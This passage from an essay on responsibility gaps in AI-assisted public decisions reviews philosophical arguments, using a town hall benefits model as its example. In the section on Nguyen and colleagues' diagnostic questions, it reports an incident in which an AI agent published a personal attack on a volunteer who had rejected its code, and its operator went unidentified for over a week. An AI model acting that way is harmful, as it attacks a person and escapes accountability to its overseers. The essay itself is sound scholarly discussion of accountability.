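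3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules in response to its surroundings. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of what such a machine does, therefore, nobody can justly be held responsible.

The argument also assumes that the machine itself cannot be responsible, which few people dispute.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but the system learns by trial and error, so it has to make mistakes on the way.

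Matthias considers whether an expert could check each result and take responsibility for it. He rejects this for software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, because people would use it precisely where there is no pathologist. With decision support, however, an expert is available to check the result. The heating allowance model also changes only when the vendor refits it, so the town could test each version before using it. His third premise is therefore weaker for this model than for the lift.

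It doesn't fail completely, because Matthias also thinks people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do. Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, describe an official who depends on the system for her knowledge of a case and so has no independent grounds for overruling it. They conclude that she should rely on such a system only after an inquiry into whether it is acceptable, and that the inquiry should be more thorough when an error would do more harm. They also conclude that the system's designers must make it possible for her to meet her obligations. The manager who buys the system could carry out this inquiry, which a single clerk could hardly do.

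A reviewer may be blameless even when he has his own grounds for doubting the software. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. The software, which is more accurate than he is, says it is benign. He has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it, and the patient dies. Suppose the software is right in 80 of every 100 such disagreements. If the radiologist always defers, 20 patients get a wrong diagnosis, but if he never defers, 80 do. He has the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the software in each of those 20 cases, but deferring is still the better policy unless he can tell which cases they are.

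### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was writing mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that blame is only one of four things that can go missing, and that bureaucracies and software that doesn't learn can cause gaps too. Their four gaps would look like this in the town hall:

| Gap | Example | What better assignment could do |
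|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody can fairly be blamed | The model fails in a way that nobody could have foreseen | Little, if the failure really was unforeseeable |
| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to each other | The clerk cannot tell a pensioner why she refused him | Some, if she also gets reasons she can understand |
| Public accountability: a public body cannot explain its decisions to a forum | The vendor keeps the model secret and no official can answer a court's questions | A lot, if a named official must answer and can obtain the evidence |
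| Active responsibility: people do not see, or cannot or will not meet, their duty to prevent harm | An analyst thinks fairness is somebody else's job | A lot for awareness, less for ability and motivation |

Assigning roles is therefore most useful for the last two gaps. It can also shrink the first, because someone whose job is to look for faults has fewer excuses for missing them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject Matthias's view that the culpability gap is intractable. They want organisations to design each system so that at least one person involved in its design or use understands its limits and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for what it does. If a manager then puts a self-driving car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, she can be to blame for a crash she could not have foreseen in detail.

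The disagreement is partly about what the manager is to blame for. Suppose the town adopts software that it knows will get about 50 of every 1,000 applications wrong, though nobody can say in advance which 50. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without proper warnings, but he separates this from responsibility for what the machine does on a given day. He also thinks that an error rate does not help decide who is responsible for a particular error.

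For an organisation, the choice to accept the risk matters more. The director can answer for the town's decision to accept 50 errors when a better system might have made 20, and for whether the people affected could appeal quickly. If she took reasonable care over both, the remaining errors may be nobody's fault.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics think existing ways of holding people responsible can handle these cases. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technologies. Lang and colleagues find that those who deny the gap generally make one of two arguments. Some say nobody did wrong if the system met an accepted standard, such as the usual standard of medical care. Others trace the error to a person, often whoever chose to delegate the task to the machine.

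*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap "a mirage". It argues that an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the designers, deployers and operators. That doesn't follow, because a landslide cannot bear responsibility either, yet this doesn't make some person responsible for every landslide. In Matthias's example, a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

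The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some harm will be nobody's fault, but deny that this is a moral problem if the risk is as low as technically feasible and fairly distributed. For example, bridges occasionally collapse even when their engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people have not yet agreed on what counts as reasonable care with AI. If engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that they met it while the rest of society disagrees.

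Some apparent responsibility gaps are gaps in knowledge. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) compares them to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement. Somebody dropped it and is to blame, but you will never find out who. The chapter contrasts both this and the problem of many hands with a true gap, in which there is nobody to blame. If the town has lost its record of who approved the threshold, it has a gap in knowledge that better records would have prevented.

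Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, explain why the debate has made so little progress. One side thinks that facts about a person's control and knowledge determine whether she is responsible, so everyone could be wrong to blame her. The other side thinks responsibility depends on our practices of holding each other responsible, including when we find resentment fitting. Oimann and Tollon found no author who took the second view and also believed that responsibility gaps exist. Tigard's flexible process fits the second view well, but it won't persuade someone who thinks it would be unjust to blame the director for something she could not control.

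An organisation can decide who must answer for its software without settling this dispute. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) agrees with the sceptics that the deploying organisation should be accountable, but argues that this accountability must shape the deployment before anything goes wrong, because otherwise it arrives mainly "as a postmortem fact". In the town hall, this would mean deciding beforehand what evidence to keep and how much the software may influence a refusal.

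### Can an organisation be responsible when no member is?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, and so can be responsible for something even when no member is fully responsible for it. Their argument draws on a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma.

Suppose three managers have to decide whether the town should adopt the scoring system. They agree to adopt it only if it is accurate enough and the clerks have time to check it.

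| Manager | Is it accurate enough? | Do clerks have time? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Adopt |
| Second | Yes | No | Reject |
| Third | No | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

If the managers vote separately on the two conditions, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the town adopts a system that two of the three would have rejected. If the clerks then turn out to have too little time, it is hard to blame any one manager. The second warned about it, the third opposed the system for another reason, and the first may have made an honest mistake. But the panel as a whole decided to adopt the system, and the town can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures.

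Holding the town responsible may let individuals hide behind it. A fine would come out of the town's budget, so residents would pay for it while the managers kept their jobs. Group responsibility should therefore add to individual responsibility instead of replacing it. An inquiry could still ask why the first manager believed the clerks had time, and whether the second kept quiet after the vote while the queues grew.

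A mathematical result suggests that a group can avoid such gaps altogether only by accepting another drawback. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports that Braham and van Hees proved this for group decisions of this kind. A procedure with neither responsibility gaps nor what they call fragmentation (roughly, different people being responsible for different parts of the result) must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome.

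The rule that every system needs a single owner therefore may not suit every decision. It suits a suspension, which is easy to reverse. Adopting the software affects thousands of people for years, so the town may prefer to decide jointly, even if that makes responsibility harder to divide.

### Arrangements that make accountability unachievable

Assigning someone a role does not guarantee that anyone can hold them to account. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes, however hard everyone tries.

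The idea of an *accountability sink* comes from Dan Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). It is a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, whose structure prevents anyone from being identified as answerable. If the pensioner complains, the clerk might point to the score, the team leader to the town's policy, and the vendor to a contract under which its software only makes recommendations. Each may be describing their own role correctly, but nobody ends up taking the blame, unlike in a moral crumple zone.

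Nguyen and colleagues looked for such conditions in 15 papers and in 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had a technical background, seven a legal one and seven a mixed social and technical one. They found 20 conditions and turned each into a diagnostic question. Four of these are especially useful for the town hall, shown here with answers for a town that has filled in its organisation chart and done nothing else:

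- **Is there a specific person in the organisation who is accountable for bad outcomes?** Yes, the head of department.
- **Does the person formally responsible have the authority to intervene?** No, because only the vendor can suspend the system.
- **Can human oversight keep up with the system?** No, since the clerk can examine only 12 of her 40 files.
- **Will the arrangement still work as the system changes?** Probably not, because nobody reviews it after an update.

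Nguyen and colleagues use "unachievable" for a range of conditions. At one end, an organisation can solve the problem with existing measures, such as a clear allocation of responsibility. Most conditions lie in the middle, where someone would have to change laws, contracts or incentives, often against the wishes of people who benefit from the present arrangement. For instance, the town could buy the right to suspend the software, but the vendor may refuse to sell it. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, as when people try to hold the AI system itself to account. The remedy there is to make a person or organisation liable regardless of fault, or not to use the system in that way.

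The evidence supports using the questions to prompt discussion, but not as a pass-or-fail test. Nguyen and colleagues searched a single database using a form of the word "unaccountable", so they were likely to find writers who already thought accountability was failing. They had conducted the interviews for a broader project. Only six of the 563 passages they coded concern formal responsibility without authority, the condition closest to the clerk's. The study therefore offers little material on this condition, although the counts do not measure how common it is in workplaces.

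Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on one case, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks with little human involvement, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software library, and nobody could identify its operator for over a week. This case is very different from an office where a known employee signs each decision. At least two of the questions also concern capacities that Nguyen and colleagues believe AI systems lack, such as the ability to experience consequences, so some conditions would be detected even in a very well-run town hall. They have not tested whether organisations that use the questions later have fewer failures.

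### A reason to welcome some gaps

Most of these writers treat a responsibility gap as something to close or explain away. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* that there is also some reason to welcome one. They imagine a government that offers financial help to people of modest means, and must choose whether officials or an AI system should decide the applications. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors. Their argument has three steps:

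1. Being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.
2. If officials decide, some of them will be responsible for wrongly refusing people. If the AI system decides alone, the same number of people are wrongly refused but, on the assumption that gaps exist, nobody is fully responsible for those refusals.
3. The government therefore has one reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

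The first step is easy to accept for punishment, blame and guilt. Munch and colleagues also make the more controversial claim that responsibility for wrongdoing is bad in itself. They ask us to imagine a parent who learns that her daughter Anna and another person are in hospital after a fight. One of them attacked the other, who only defended herself. The parent would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody could ever find out who was.

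In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) had already argued that machines could relieve people of the burden of choosing between two moral obligations that they cannot both meet. Munch and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary wrongdoing, including wrongdoing by people who feel no guilt about it.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that responsibility gaps are undesirable by nature, as calamities are. This seems to be mostly a point about the word "gap", since Munch and colleagues could call the same situation an absence of responsibility and keep their argument.

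A better objection is that automation also takes away people's chance to be responsible for good decisions. Munch and colleagues answer that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than gaining the same amount of credit. That may be true of their example, a recruiter who rejects someone because of race, but most of a careful clerk's errors are honest mistakes. These are hardly wrongdoing, so she benefits much less from not being responsible for them.

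The argument also fits decision support poorly, because it depends on the machine deciding alone, whereas the clerk still signs the refusals. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI system shared responsibility for an error, people shifted it towards the human, even when that meant blaming themselves. In the experiment with ALEX-3, by contrast, some managers accepted less accountability, so the setting probably matters. But if the clerk blames herself for a refusal she had no time to examine, she carries the burden that Munch and colleagues want to remove, without the control that might justify it.

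Full automation would spare her this, but it might take away a job she finds meaningful. Munch and colleagues accept that replacing people for their own moral good could be paternalistic, and that the paternalism may outweigh the benefit.

The pensioner who was wrongly refused suffers the same initial harm whether a clerk or a machine decided. Afterwards he needs a correction, the missing money and an explanation. The town can provide all of these without blaming anyone, so the absence of blame need not leave him worse off. The greater danger is to later applicants. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can legitimately avoid blame have less reason to prevent errors. If the error rate rose from 50 in 1,000 to 70 because nobody felt responsible for it, 20 more households in every 1,000 would receive wrong decisions.

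The victim could also end up bearing some of the AI system's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for an incident between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Since an AI system cannot pay, its share had to go to the other three parties. In one scenario, three participants gave the victim 10 percent, the deployer 40, the user 35 and the AI system 15. If the deployer absorbed all of the AI system's share, the victim's would stay at 10 percent. If a third of it went to the victim, her share would rise to 15 percent and her compensation would fall accordingly.

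Lang and colleagues suggest that clinicians, hospitals and software developers each voluntarily take some responsibility for harm even when they are not strictly to blame. This would protect the person harmed without pretending that somebody was at fault. In the town hall, the head of department could apologise to the pensioner, explain what went wrong and look for others affected by the same error, while the vendor could pay for part of the repair. The clerk would not have to accept blame for a score she could not check. Because a busy or embarrassed head of department might not volunteer, the town would do better to make these tasks part of her job before the first complaint arrives.
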